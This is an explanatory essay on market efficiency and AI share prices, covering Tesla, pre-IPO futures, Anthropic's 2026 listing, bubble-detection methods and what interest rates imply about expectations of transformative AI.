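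Many individuals trade Tesla through options. The *Financial Times*, citing Goldman Sachs, reported in November 2021 that investors were trading options covering $241 billion of Tesla shares each day, compared with $112 billion for all the other companies in the S&P 500 except Amazon. Heavy buying of call options can push up the share price. A dealer who sells a call on 100 shares might buy 40 of them as protection. If the price rises and the option becomes more likely to pay off, the dealer may need to own 60 and buy another 20, which adds to the rise. When the price falls, the dealer sells shares, which adds to the fall. This can exaggerate movements over days or weeks, but it poorly explains a high price that lasts for years, because the options expire and the dealers sell their shares.

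### Do the obstacles matter for a company like Tesla?

Defenders of efficiency reply that these arguments don't fit Tesla, which is one of the largest and most heavily traded companies in the world. ORTEX estimated that buying back all the shares sold short would take 1.8 days of normal trading volume. Professionals who thought Tesla overpriced were free to short it, and in early 2020 they did so on a record scale. They were wrong, since the shares then cost about a tenth of what they cost now. Sceptics have made money at other times. By late July 2026, with the shares down nearly 30% for the year, short sellers had gained about $9.08 billion on paper, according to S3 figures that Webull cited. Equibles' *Short Interest Rose in 14 of 16 AI Stocks in Early November* shows that professionals are still willing to bet against AI companies in general.

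Defenders of the hypothesis can add that selling short is only one way to act on a low opinion of Tesla. Pension funds and mutual funds that own the shares can sell them. Pessimists who fear that the share price could double can buy put options, which give them the right to sell at a fixed price and limit their loss to what they paid for the options.

The reply is convincing against the kind of error that Lamont and Thaler found, because a mispricing like Palm's would show up as a high fee for borrowing the shares, and Tesla's fee is tiny. It is also convincing against any large error that traders expect public evidence to expose within months, because a short seller or a buyer of puts could profit from it quickly.

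Arbitrage is much weaker against an error that might take ten years to disappear. In the earlier example of a share at twice its true value, a short seller would gain only about 7% a year, while facing yearly swings of 50% and, with Tesla, the chance of another rise like the one in 2020. Puts don't help much. With swings of that size, a one-year put at the current price costs nearly a fifth of the share price, so the shares have to fall by nearly a fifth within the year before the buyer makes a profit. Fund managers who avoid Tesla also take a risk, because clients compare them with an index that contains it.

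The short position may therefore be small because few professionals think Tesla is badly overpriced, or because many do but consider shorting it too dangerous. The second explanation becomes more likely if nearly all the funds that are free to choose how much Tesla they own hold much less than its weight in the index.

### Betting on laboratories that had no shares to trade

Until recently, investors could trade shares in Tesla but not in the leading American AI laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI. The nearest substitutes were shares in large companies that owned part of them. Taboga notes that Amazon has invested in both, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

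These stakes were too small to make the owners' share prices a useful gauge of AI progress. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, worth about $135 billion. Microsoft was worth about $4 trillion, so the stake made up only 3.4% of its value. OpenAI's futures fell 5.0% in the two days around the release of Kimi K3, and an equal fall in OpenAI's value would have cut Microsoft's by only 0.17%. Microsoft's shares fell 0.5% in those two days and Amazon's fell 3.0%, but other news could easily account for both. An owner also sells computing power to the laboratory and competes with it for customers, so the laboratory's success can help or hurt the owner in ways unrelated to the stake.

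The futures offered a more direct bet. They are perpetual contracts, which never expire, and trade on cryptocurrency exchanges. Once a company's shares are listed, regular payments between the contract's buyers and sellers keep its price close to the share price. Before the listing, there is no listed share to trade against the contract, so traders can't buy the cheaper of the two and sell the more expensive one. Enthusiasm on one side can therefore move the contract's price a long way.

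The amounts at stake were also small. Open positions in the Anthropic contracts on two exchanges totaled about $422 million shortly before the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Contracts Draw About $422 Million in Prelisting Open Interest* (2026). The contracts' prices implied that the company was worth about $1.7 trillion, roughly 4,000 times as much.

Pre-IPO perpetual futures have a mixed record as forecasts. When SpaceX listed in June 2026, its shares opened at $150, above the offer price of $135 but well below the futures price of about $176 that morning, according to 金融界's *AI抛售潮压不住市场热情！Anthropic(ANT.US)永续合约押注“上市即涨”，隐含估值约达1.7万亿美元* (2026). 中金在线's *Pre-IPO永续合约提前“定价”IPO* (2026) says the contracts correctly predicted a first-day premium of 40%, which doesn't fit an opening price only 11% above the offer. For Anthropic, the futures implied $98 a share on November 10, when the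 company was planning to charge $70 to $78, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Pre-IPO Contract Implies $98 Share Price Above Offer Range* (2026). The shares closed their first day within a dollar of $98.

The contracts seem useful for judging whether traders thought a piece of news was good or bad for a laboratory, and roughly how much they would pay on the first day. They are poor evidence of what the company is worth, because forecasting the first day's price correctly only requires predicting other buyers' enthusiasm.

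### Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. The offering was the largest on record. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares, including those that staff options and convertible notes may create. At $83 each, the 13.4 billion shares that exist now are worth $1.11 trillion.

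| Date | Price |
|---|---|
| November 18, offer | $83.00 |
| November 19, open | $111.50 |
| November 19, close | $97.17 |
| November 20, close | $88.30 |
| November 24, low | $75.85 |
| November 30, before the open | about $91.88 |
| December 2 | above $100 |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported that most of the first day's retreat came within about half an hour. *앤트로픽, 공모가 밑돌았는데 솔라나 토큰화 주식 보유자는 6일 만에 약 12만 명* (채, 2026) reported the low of November 24, and *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) reported the recovery. The 13.4 billion shares lost nearly $480 billion in value in four trading days, measured from the highest of these prices to the lowest.

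The supply of shares is one likely reason for such large swings. MarketWatch calculated in *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) that the offering covered only 8.4% of the company. Lock-up agreements stop most other holders from selling for now, although staff could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day. Up to 303 million more become eligible for sale on December 15 and the same number on January 5, then two batches of 353 million by February 2. By then, the number of shares that can trade will have more than doubled, to about 2.75 billion.

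As with Palm, a small group of optimists can set the price while so few shares are available. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. However, short sellers have been adding to their positions, according to *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*, so pessimists can still bet against the stock.

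MarketWatch's columnist expects the extra supply of shares to push the price down as lock-ups end. But the dates are in the prospectus, so if the semi-strong form holds, the price already reflects them. Past evidence is slightly against the hypothesis. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka found in 2001 that shares lost 1.5% on average, relative to the market, in the three days around the end of a lock-up. Index funds also buy shares on a known date. Anthropic's shares rose about 11% on November 27, two trading days before they were due to join a large-company index, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

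### Is a laboratory's share price easier to read than Tesla's?

Anthropic's share price is simpler to interpret than Tesla's in one important way, because Anthropic earns its money from AI models and has no car business to value separately. Investors can also check their forecasts against its sales, which are already large. Revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

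Anthropic's share price is so far worse for measuring reactions to particular news. Estimating a market model takes at least 120 days of ordinary trading, which Anthropic will not have until about May 2027. If its daily standard deviation is 7 percentage points, which is plausible from the first two weeks, a one-day abnormal return has to exceed about 14 points to stand out from ordinary price movements, compared with 5.9 for Tesla. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) reported that on November 23 Anthropic's shares fell while those of AI infrastructure companies surged on the return of Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Someone using Anthropic's price to measure hopes for AI would have drawn the wrong conclusion that day.

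More trading will reduce the noise, but a laboratory's shares will still reflect its position among competitors as well as the progress of the technology. Suppose investors expect Anthropic to earn 30% of all profits from frontier models. A breakthrough at another laboratory raises their forecast of total profits by 20% but lowers Anthropic's expected share to 25%. The value of Anthropic's profits changes by a factor of

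1.20 × 25/30 = 1.00

so the shares don't move, although investors now expect much more from AI.

A second listed laboratory would help separate the two effects, and Stan reported that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. If both companies' shares rise after a new model's release, investors have probably raised their forecast for the whole industry. If one rises and the other falls, they have probably changed their minds about which laboratory will win the customers.

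## Are AI share prices too high?

A price that traders can't easily correct may still be right. Some economists have proposed reasons why rational investors would pay high prices for AI shares. Others think investors are repeating a mistake they made about earlier new industries, or claim to have found signs of a bubble in the prices themselves.

### How uncertainty raises a price

Pastor and Veronesi, in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, argue that a company is worth more when investors are less sure how fast it will grow. The reason is in the formula P = D/(r − g). At a discount rate of 10%, a company whose payouts are certain to grow by 6% a year is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.06) = 25 times next year's payout. If growth will be either 4% or 8%, with equal odds, the average is still 6%, but the value is

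0.5 × 1/(0.10 − 0.04) + 0.5 × 1/(0.10 − 0.08) ≈ 33

times next year's payout. Fast growth would add 25 to the multiple, while slow growth would take away only about 8.

The effect depends heavily on the discount rate:

| Discount rate | Growth certain to be 6% | Growth of 4% or 8% | Gain from uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 16.7 | 18.8 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 25.0 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 9% | 33.3 | 60.0 | 80% |

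No company can grow by 8% for ever, but the argument also works over a limited period. Suppose that Tesla, which earns 88 cents a share at the latest quarter's rate, pays out nothing for 15 years and then sells for 20 times its earnings, and that investors require a return of 9% a year. If they were certain of 20% annual earnings growth, they would pay $74 a share. If they saw equal odds of no growth and 40% growth, the average would still be 20%, but they would pay $378, slightly more than Tesla's price on December 7. The share would turn out to be worth about $750 with 40% growth and about $5 with none, so investors could lose 99% of their money even though they had paid a fair price.

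However, enough uncertainty can justify almost any price, so Pastor and Veronesi asked how much it would take to explain the Nasdaq's peak in 2000. They judged the amount high but plausible. They add that this uncertainty might also explain why Nasdaq shares were so volatile, since uncertain investors revise their forecasts more when news arrives. Tesla's shares are volatile too, but that doesn't show that uncertainty explains their price, because shares that people buy in the hope of a quick resale are also volatile.

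*This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) applied these ideas to AI shares. It also applied a later paper by Pastor and Veronesi, which explains why prices can fall even when a technology succeeds. While a new technology is small, investors can spread the risk of its failure across other holdings. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, so they require a higher return and pay less for the shares. Prices should then start falling while profits are still expected to rise. The Nasdaq crash doesn't fit this well, because Nasdaq companies' profits fell sharply along with their share prices.

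### What the companies' own spending implies

The companies building AI data centres are betting on it with their own money. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use that spending to work out how large a gain in productivity managers must expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts put the total at $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. The calculation assumes that the spending just breaks even:

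1. Before the boom, the companies only replaced equipment as it wore out. If it loses a quarter of its value each year, $155 billion a year maintains a stock of 155/0.25 = $620 billion.
2. The stock that companies want is proportional to their productivity. If productivity is multiplied by B, they want equipment worth 620 × B.
3. From 2024 to 2027 they therefore pay for one year's wear on the old stock, for the expansion, and for three years' wear on the new stock. That comes to 620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 0.75 × B).
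4. Actual and forecast spending over the four years is $2,452 billion, which makes B about 2.7.

Managers are thus behaving as if AI had made this part of their business 2.7 times as productive. The figure for individual companies ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

Share prices enter at the next stage, when Wachter and Wachter estimate the chance of further booms after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, a yield of 1.06%. With a discount rate of about 8% after inflation, r − g = 1.06% means that dividends must grow by about 7% a year. A boom multiplies AI productivity by 2.7, a gain of 169%, so the yearly chance of one has to be about

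0.07/1.69 ≈ 4%

This rough estimate attributes all dividend growth to AI booms. If dividends would have grown by 2% a year without them, the chance falls to 3%. Using a discount rate of 7% instead of 8% also lowers the chance, to about 3.5%.

More importantly, the 4% can't be used to defend share prices, because the calculation assumes that the S&P 500 is correctly priced. The investment figures are better evidence, since managers lose by wasting money and have information that shareholders lack. But managers can be wrong together, as they were when telecoms companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Companies may also be racing each other, each building enough to serve customers that only one of them can win. Wachter and Wachter accept both possibilities, and wrote in slides presenting the paper that the spending means either a productivity boom or "the largest misallocation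 of capital in history".

Even if the boom is real, the model doesn't produce a share price like Tesla's, which is about 418 times earnings. With a 4% yearly chance of further booms, AI businesses should sell for about 14 times earnings if investors require a return of 15% a year, and about 34 times if they require 10%.

### AI shares as insurance

Investors might also pay extra for AI shares because they fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models people who expect that a sudden leap in AI could cost them their income, and who buy AI shares because those shares would rise if that happened. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from an outline by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. Chen's preface lists several errors, including an incorrect proposition about when people would choose to block AI, but the model's share prices don't depend on that proposition.

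In the model, the leap raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as much as before. Dividends from AI companies rise from 15% to 32% of all dividends. Since the total has grown as well, that is a 3.2-fold increase, compared with 1.2-fold for other companies. A household that has lost a quarter of its consumption also values an extra dollar more. With the risk aversion that the model assumes, it values the dollar 0.75⁻⁴ ≈ 3.2 times as much. AI shares therefore pay most when the household most needs money, and even a small chance of the leap raises their price:

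| Yearly chance of the leap | AI shares, price as a multiple of dividends | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

The premium on AI shares comes far more from their value as insurance than from growth. If the household kept its share and became 50% richer with everyone else, AI shares would cost only about 4% more than others at a 1% chance. The possibility of human extinction lowers the premium, since insurance is useless if nobody survives. If a fifth of such leaps caused extinction, the ratio at a 1% chance would fall from 2.0 to 1.7.

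Chen disagrees with Wachter and Wachter about who gains from AI. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a boom makes the typical investor richer. AI shares then pay off when investors need the money least, so investors require a higher return and pay less for them. In Chen's model, investors are poorer after a leap in AI, so they accept a lower return on AI shares and pay more for them. Chen's model is more plausible if shareholders live mostly on wages that AI threatens, and Wachter and Wachter's is more plausible if they live mostly on their investments.

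There is little evidence yet that people buy AI shares as insurance. Buyers of insurance should expect low returns, but the shares that rose most with AI use between 2024 and 2026 earned unusually high ones, although a run of good surprises could explain that. The premium also depends on households being unable to buy stakes in private AI companies. If the premium were large, Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should have reduced what investors would pay for substitutes. The model's numbers are also assumptions, and they don't match the overall level of prices. The highest multiple in the table is 26.5 times dividends, while the S&P 500 trades at 94 times dividends.

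### High prices that pay for the growth

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that AI share prices need not be either justified or a bubble. High share prices encourage companies to invest, and the data centres and equipment remain after the prices fall, so an overvaluation can make the economy permanently richer.

The economy in Caballero's model can settle with a little AI equipment or a lot. With a lot, more income goes to the owners of capital, who save more as they grow richer and accept lower returns, which makes it worthwhile to maintain that much equipment. An economy that starts with little equipment can reach that point only if investors overestimate the returns for a time, because the returns along the way are too low for investors who value the equipment correctly.

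The belief then has to last until companies have installed enough equipment. Investors learn from disappointing results, so the extra return they expect shrinks from x at first to x/(1 + h × t) after t years, where h measures how fast they learn. As companies install more equipment, less optimism is enough to sustain the boom. The figures in this table are invented. They assume that investors first expect an extra 6 percentage points a year and that companies need five years to install enough equipment.

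| Year | Extra return investors must expect | What slow learners expect (h = 0.25) | What fast learners expect (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The slow learners stay optimistic enough throughout. Within a year the fast learners are no longer optimistic enough, so share prices crash, investment dries up and the economy gradually returns to where it began.

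Shareholders overpay in both cases, because they never receive the extra return. Workers' wages end up higher if the boom succeeds and no lower than before if it fails. On this view, AI share prices could be too high even if AI transforms the economy and the spending proves useful. Caballero doesn't fit the model to data, so the model can't show how close the present boom is to either outcome.

### When investors price every rival as the winner

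The best-developed argument that AI shares are overpriced is that investors underestimate competition. Bradford Cornell and Aswath Damodaran described this error in 2020 as the "big market delusion". Investors see that a new market will be huge and value each company in it as a likely winner, although the companies are competing for the same customers. Each price can look reasonable by itself even though the companies cannot all earn enough to justify their prices.

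*Big Market Delusion* (Arnott, Cornell and Wu, 2021) applied the idea to electric cars. At the end of January 2021, eight electric-car specialists were worth $1.0 trillion, after rising more than sevenfold in a year. Traditional carmakers were worth $1.1 trillion and had about 42 times as much revenue. Tesla was worth $752 billion, or 28 times its yearly sales, compared with an average of 1.1 times for traditional carmakers. The other seven specialists were worth $268 billion, enough to buy both Toyota and Ferrari. One of them, the truck company Nikola, had almost no revenue.

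All eight specialists more than doubled in value, although investors should have marked down Tesla's rivals if they expected Tesla to dominate. The shared rise alone doesn't prove that investors were wrong. Eight companies that each have a one-in-eight chance of winning a $1 trillion prize are correctly priced at $125 billion each, and all of them should rise if the prize grows. The argument that they were overpriced therefore depends on the size of the prize. The car industry as a whole had gained 70% in value in three years, and Arnott and colleagues saw no reason why a change of motor would make it so much more profitable, given how hard carmakers compete.

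The warning proved right for most of the group, though not immediately. Nine months later, *The streaking stocks of the new Big Three* (Hetzner, 2021) reported that investors had pushed the market values of Tesla, Rivian and Lucid above those of major carmakers. By January 2023 the boom was over, and *Entire electric vehicle market is a car crash for investor returns* (The Irish Times, 2023) said the warning had been borne out. Nikola filed for bankruptcy in 2025. Tesla's shares, however, have risen from about $265, adjusted for a later split, to $368. That is just under 6% a year, a poor return for such a risky share but not a collapse.

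Robert Arnott has since made the same argument about AI. *AI May Be Another ‘Big Market Delusion’* (Gard, 2025) quotes his warning against assuming that a disruptive technology will be "a money machine", because new competitors tend to overtake the early leaders. Nvidia's shares cost $115 at the time, valuing the company at about $2.8 trillion. By August 2026 it was worth more than $5.4 trillion. As with electric cars, the warning concerns the whole group and may yet prove right about it, but it was a poor guide to Nvidia's value over the next year and a half.

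### Adding up the robotaxi companies

To apply the same test to robotaxis, suppose that by 2040 all robotaxi companies together drive one trillion paid miles a year, about 30% of what Americans now drive. The other assumptions are the same as in the earlier estimate of the fleet needed to justify Tesla's price: $1.33 a mile, a 20% margin after tax, a business worth 20 times its annual profit, and a required return of 9%. The industry would make a profit of $266 billion a year and be worth $5.3 trillion at the end of 2040, or about $1.59 trillion today.

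How much of that Tesla's price already uses up depends on how much of the price one attributes to robotaxis:

| Robotaxi value in each Tesla share | Total | Share of the whole industry | Left for all other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $283 (everything except cars and energy) | $1.12 trillion | 70% | $0.47 trillion |
| $123 (Morgan Stanley's figure) | $0.49 trillion | 31% | $1.11 trillion |
| $81 (after Morgan Stanley's figures for software and robots) | $0.32 trillion | 20% | $1.27 trillion |

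In the first row, Tesla has to win 70% of the market against Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and several Chinese companies. If Alphabet's shareholders expected Waymo to win half of the market, they would value it at about $0.8 trillion. Waymo and Tesla's $1.12 trillion would then add up to more than the whole industry is worth. In the lower rows, the industry is worth more than enough to support both valuations.

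Competition could cause the test to fail even if robotaxis become very popular. If it pushed the margin down to 10%, the industry would be worth $0.80 trillion, less than the value for Tesla alone in the first row. Conversely, two trillion miles would double the industry's value.

Nobody can complete the sum from market prices, because Waymo and Zoox have no shares of their own and make up small parts of Alphabet and Amazon. Price movements are some evidence against a delusion, though. Uber's and Lyft's shares jumped after Tesla's disappointing Cybercab event, and Zhipu's fell when Moonshot released Kimi K3, so investors weren't ignoring competition, although they could still have valued the companies too highly in total.

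### Tests for explosive prices

Some researchers look for bubbles in the price record alone. Suppose that a share costs more than it is worth and people hold it only to sell it on. They require a return of 1% a month, and each month there is a 5% chance that the bubble bursts and the excess disappears. To make up for that risk, the excess has to grow by

1.01/0.95 − 1 ≈ 6.3%

in every month that the bubble survives, which doubles it in less than a year. The value of a mature company's profits rarely grows that fast, so the share price should start to climb in a recognisable way.

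A test for this fits a line that predicts each day's price from the previous day's:

price today = a + δ × price yesterday + noise

If δ is 1, the price is a random walk, and past rises don't help predict future ones. If δ is above 1, a high price tends to be followed by a still higher one. With δ at 1.005 and a at zero, the expected price of a $100 share after 100 days is $165. Researchers refit the line each time they add a day of data. They date the start of a bubble to when the evidence that δ is above 1 passes a threshold, and the end to when that evidence falls back below the threshold.

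*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026), first posted in April 2026, improves on an older test for bubbles that assumes random price movements are equally large throughout. AI shares have calm and turbulent periods, and the older test easily misclassifies turbulence as explosive growth. It found bubbles in 11 of 12 large technology and chip companies between 2022 and 2026, while the new test found them in six. The new test also requires the signal to last two months before it counts as the start of a bubble.

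| Company | Bubble period, according to the new test |
|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC | from September 2025 |
| Alphabet | from October 2025 |
| Micron | from October 2025 |

The last three were still in progress when the data ended in 2026. Elsewhere in the paper, Sarkar and Wells estimate that Nvidia's bubble ran from January to August 2024. They find no bubble for Tesla between 2022 and 2026.

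Later prices don't suggest that these shares were far too expensive. Tesla's highest split-adjusted close during its bubble period was $294. The shares now cost $368, so even someone who bought at that peak has a small gain. Nvidia's shares reached $147 in November 2024, two months after its bubble had supposedly ended. That bubble began just after Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had tripled, so the price may have grown explosively because the business did.

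The choice of companies also makes false alarms more likely. About one random walk in ten passes the test's threshold by luck, though the two-month rule should remove some of those. Sarkar and Wells chose the companies for their current market value, so most were companies whose shares had risen a great deal. Among 500 random walks, about 50 would pass the threshold, and many of the twelve biggest winners would be among them.

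### What Tesla's options implied

Biagini, Gonon and colleagues (2024) used option prices instead in *Detecting asset price bubbles using deep learning*, with a method they first posted in 2022. The prices of call options, which let traders buy a share at various fixed prices, show how likely traders think each future share price is. In the mathematics of option pricing, a share has a bubble if it costs more than the average of those future prices, discounted to today.

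The researchers simulated option prices for 50,000 imaginary shares, half of them with a bubble in this sense, and trained a neural network to tell the two halves apart. They then applied it to real option prices. For Tesla, the network estimated the probability of a bubble at 1.3% in January 2016 and much higher on three later dates. The share prices in this table are adjusted for the split.

| Date | Probability of a bubble | Tesla's price | Change by January 3, 2023 | Change by December 7, 2026 |
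|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 2021 | 70.1% | $403 | −73% | −9% |
| February 1, 2022 | 95.0% | $310 | −65% | +19% |
| July 17, 2022 | 98.9% | $240 | −55% | +53% |

Someone who sold on any of these dates and bought back in January 2023 did very well, and Biagini and colleagues note that their high readings generally came shortly before large falls. The method looks much worse over a longer period, because it gave its strongest indication of a bubble when the shares were cheapest, and a buyer on that date has since earned about 10% a year. Rising interest rates and Musk's sales of Tesla shares to buy Twitter also contributed to the fall in 2022.

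The probabilities depend on how common bubbles are. Half of the simulated shares had one, so the network starts from a 50% chance. If only one real share in ten has a bubble, a reading of 70.1% corresponds to a probability of about 21%, and 98.9% to about 91%. That assumes the simulations resemble real markets. When the researchers tested a network on a type of simulated price it had not been trained on, it was right between 50% and 96% of the time.

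Tesla is also an unusual case for an option-based test, because so many individuals buy its call options in the hope of a large gain. Their buying makes options that pay off only at very high share prices expensive. A network could then classify the shares as a bubble when only the options were overpriced.

### Can a test find a bubble without knowing the value?

The two methods contradict each other about Tesla. The price test dates the end of the bubble in its shares to March 2021 and finds no other from 2022 onwards, but the option test gave its highest readings in 2022. They can't both be measuring how far the share price was above the company's true value, and neither uses any information about Tesla's profits.

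A bubble is the difference between a share's price and its value. Only the price can be observed, so a test for a bubble has to assume how the value behaves. The price test assumes that value doesn't grow explosively. That is reasonable for a water company, but AI companies are valued on the chance that their profits will grow that way. Suppose good results raise the chance that the product of the invented company from earlier succeeds from 10% to 40% and then to 90%. The company's price rises from $100 to $250 to $500, which looks like a bubble even though each price is right.

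Because of this version of the joint hypothesis problem, such a test can show only that a price rose in a way that steady growth and ordinary luck would seldom produce, not that the price was too high. Nor does a negative result rule out overpricing, since the test would not flag a share that had traded at twice its true value for ten years without its price growth accelerating.

An analyst can learn more by checking whether earnings forecasts rose along with the price, as they did for Nvidia. If a price doubles while forecasts stay the same, either investors have started to require a lower return or they are paying for something forecasters don't see. This check is difficult for Tesla, because most of its value depends on profits after 2030 and few analysts publish forecasts that far ahead.

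### How often do steep rises end in crashes?

One way to assess AI share prices is to count how often similar rises in the past ended in a crash. *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, identifies 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which the shares of a US industry at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares then crashed, losing at least 40% within the next two years.

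The risk of a crash grew with the size of the rise. Industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points crashed about 20% of the time, and those that had beaten it by 150 points about 80% of the time. Crashes of this size are much rarer in ordinary periods, so a steep rise does indicate higher risk.

But the average return after a steep rise wasn't unusually low, because many of the industries that didn't crash kept rising. Suppose that a fair return over two years is 20%. If an industry has a 53% chance of losing 40%, its price is still fair if it gains 88% the rest of the time:

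0.53 × (−40%) + 0.47 × 88% ≈ 20%

The investors in Pastor and Veronesi's model would expect odds like these, so a high crash rate is compatible with efficient prices. Someone who sold every industry that had doubled would have avoided the crashes but missed the gains. Prices usually kept rising for some months before a crash, which would have cost short sellers money.

Tesla's share price is high compared with its earnings, but it hasn't recently risen steeply, so the study's crash rates don't apply to it. The shares closed at $389 on December 6, 2024, and have fallen slightly in the two years since. The crash rates are more relevant to chipmakers such as Micron, though the study covers whole industries, and single companies crash more often.

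Greenwood, Shleifer and You also found that rises that ended in crashes had higher volatility, faster price acceleration and more new share issues than those that didn't. New share issues are clearly present in AI, since SpaceX and Anthropic both went public in 2026. Companies like to sell shares when they think investors are paying too much, but they also sell them when they have data centres to build. Anthropic has both reasons to sell.

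## Do stock and bond prices show whether investors expect AI to transform the economy?

In a January 2023 essay, *AGI and the EMH*, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that anyone who wants to know whether investors expect transformative AI should look at long-term interest rates instead of share prices. They count AI as transformative if it raises economic growth to at least 30% a year or causes human extinction. Either outcome would change living standards for everyone, whereas a share price depends on one company's prospects.

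### Four reasons to distrust share prices

In an appendix to the essay, Chow and colleagues call it futile to extract such forecasts from share prices, and give four reasons.

The most important point, which nothing since 2023 has weakened, is that shares would be worthless after an extinction, so a high price can reflect only the hope that AI goes well. Hope and fear can also offset each other, leaving the price unchanged. If investors see a 20% chance that AI kills everyone and expect profits to be 25% higher otherwise, a share that would be worth $100 without AI is still worth 0.80 × $125 = $100.

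Shareholders may also miss out on the profits if AI goes well. When Chow and colleagues were writing, OpenAI capped its investors' returns. They also thought a government might well nationalise a company with such powerful technology. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025, but the political risk remains. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued in an op-ed that the public should own half of the big AI companies. A government is more likely to take over a company that has transformed the economy than one that sells coding tools, so this risk matters less for forecasts of the next few years.

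The third reason was that the company that builds transformative AI might have no publicly traded shares. One reader replied that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI should be visible in Microsoft's share price. OpenAI might eventually pay Microsoft $105 billion, and Microsoft's market value was ten times its revenue, so the reader estimated that the stake could add $1 trillion, or 60%, to that value. But that multiple applies to yearly revenue, so if the $105 billion arrived over ten years, the same method would give about 6%. Microsoft's shares rose about 1% when it announced the deal, which many investors already expected. The third reason is much weaker now that Anthropic has listed its shares and OpenAI plans to.

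Faster growth can lower share prices because it raises the discount rate as well as profits. At a discount rate of 5% and growth of 2%, a share costs 1/(0.05 − 0.02) ≈ 33 times next year's payout. If growth rises to 5% and the discount rate also rises by 3 points, to 8%, the multiple stays at 33. If the discount rate instead rises by 6 points, to 11%, the multiple falls to 17. Economists disagree about which case is more realistic.

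Readers of Chow and colleagues objected that investors can get around this last problem by comparing AI shares with other shares, since a higher discount rate lowers the price of both. Suppose that an AI company will make a single payout in 20 years and an ordinary company will make one in 10. News about AI doubles the AI company's expected payout and raises the discount rate from 7% to 10%. The AI share gains only 15%, so its price alone shows little of the good news. But the ordinary share loses 24%, so the AI share gains 52% relative to it.

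Comparing an AI company's share price with another company's can't detect fear of extinction, which lowers both prices by the same percentage. The comparison also can't separate expected profits from their timing, because a higher interest rate lowers the share price more for the company whose profits come later. A relative gain shows only that investors expect AI companies to do better than others, which could happen with ordinary economic growth. One reader also pointed out that the comparison has no baseline, because nobody knows what Nvidia would be worth if investors expected no AI boom.

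### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. The US government sells bonds with terms of up to 30 years, called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yield doesn't depend on which AI laboratory wins or how much profit it makes.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the academic version of the essay, use a standard formula for this rate. With slightly different symbols, it is

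r = ρ + γg − ½γ²v

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. Rho (ρ) measures impatience, including the chance of dying before spending the money. Gamma (γ) measures how much people dislike having more to spend in some years than in others. The last term depends on v, the variance of growth, which measures how uncertain people are about growth.

People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. With a rate of time preference (ρ) of 1%, an elasticity of marginal utility (γ) of 1 and no uncertainty, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

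Fear of extinction also discourages saving. If humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year, someone who lends $10 today has only an even chance of being alive to enjoy the repayment. To compensate, the repayment has to be $20, which is an interest rate of 100%.

Uncertainty has the opposite effect, because people save more when they fear a bad future. Suppose γ is 2, and AI raises expected growth from 2% to 5% and the standard deviation of growth from 2 to 20 percentage points. The rate then falls from 4.9% to 3.0%.

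The same logic gives a yield for a 30-year bond. The figures below assume that growth is 1.8% a year without transformative AI, and that AI either raises growth to 30% after 15 years or kills everyone before the bond pays out:

| Chance of transformative AI | Yield if it brings 30% growth | Yield if it brings extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
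| 90% | 10.3% | 11.0% |

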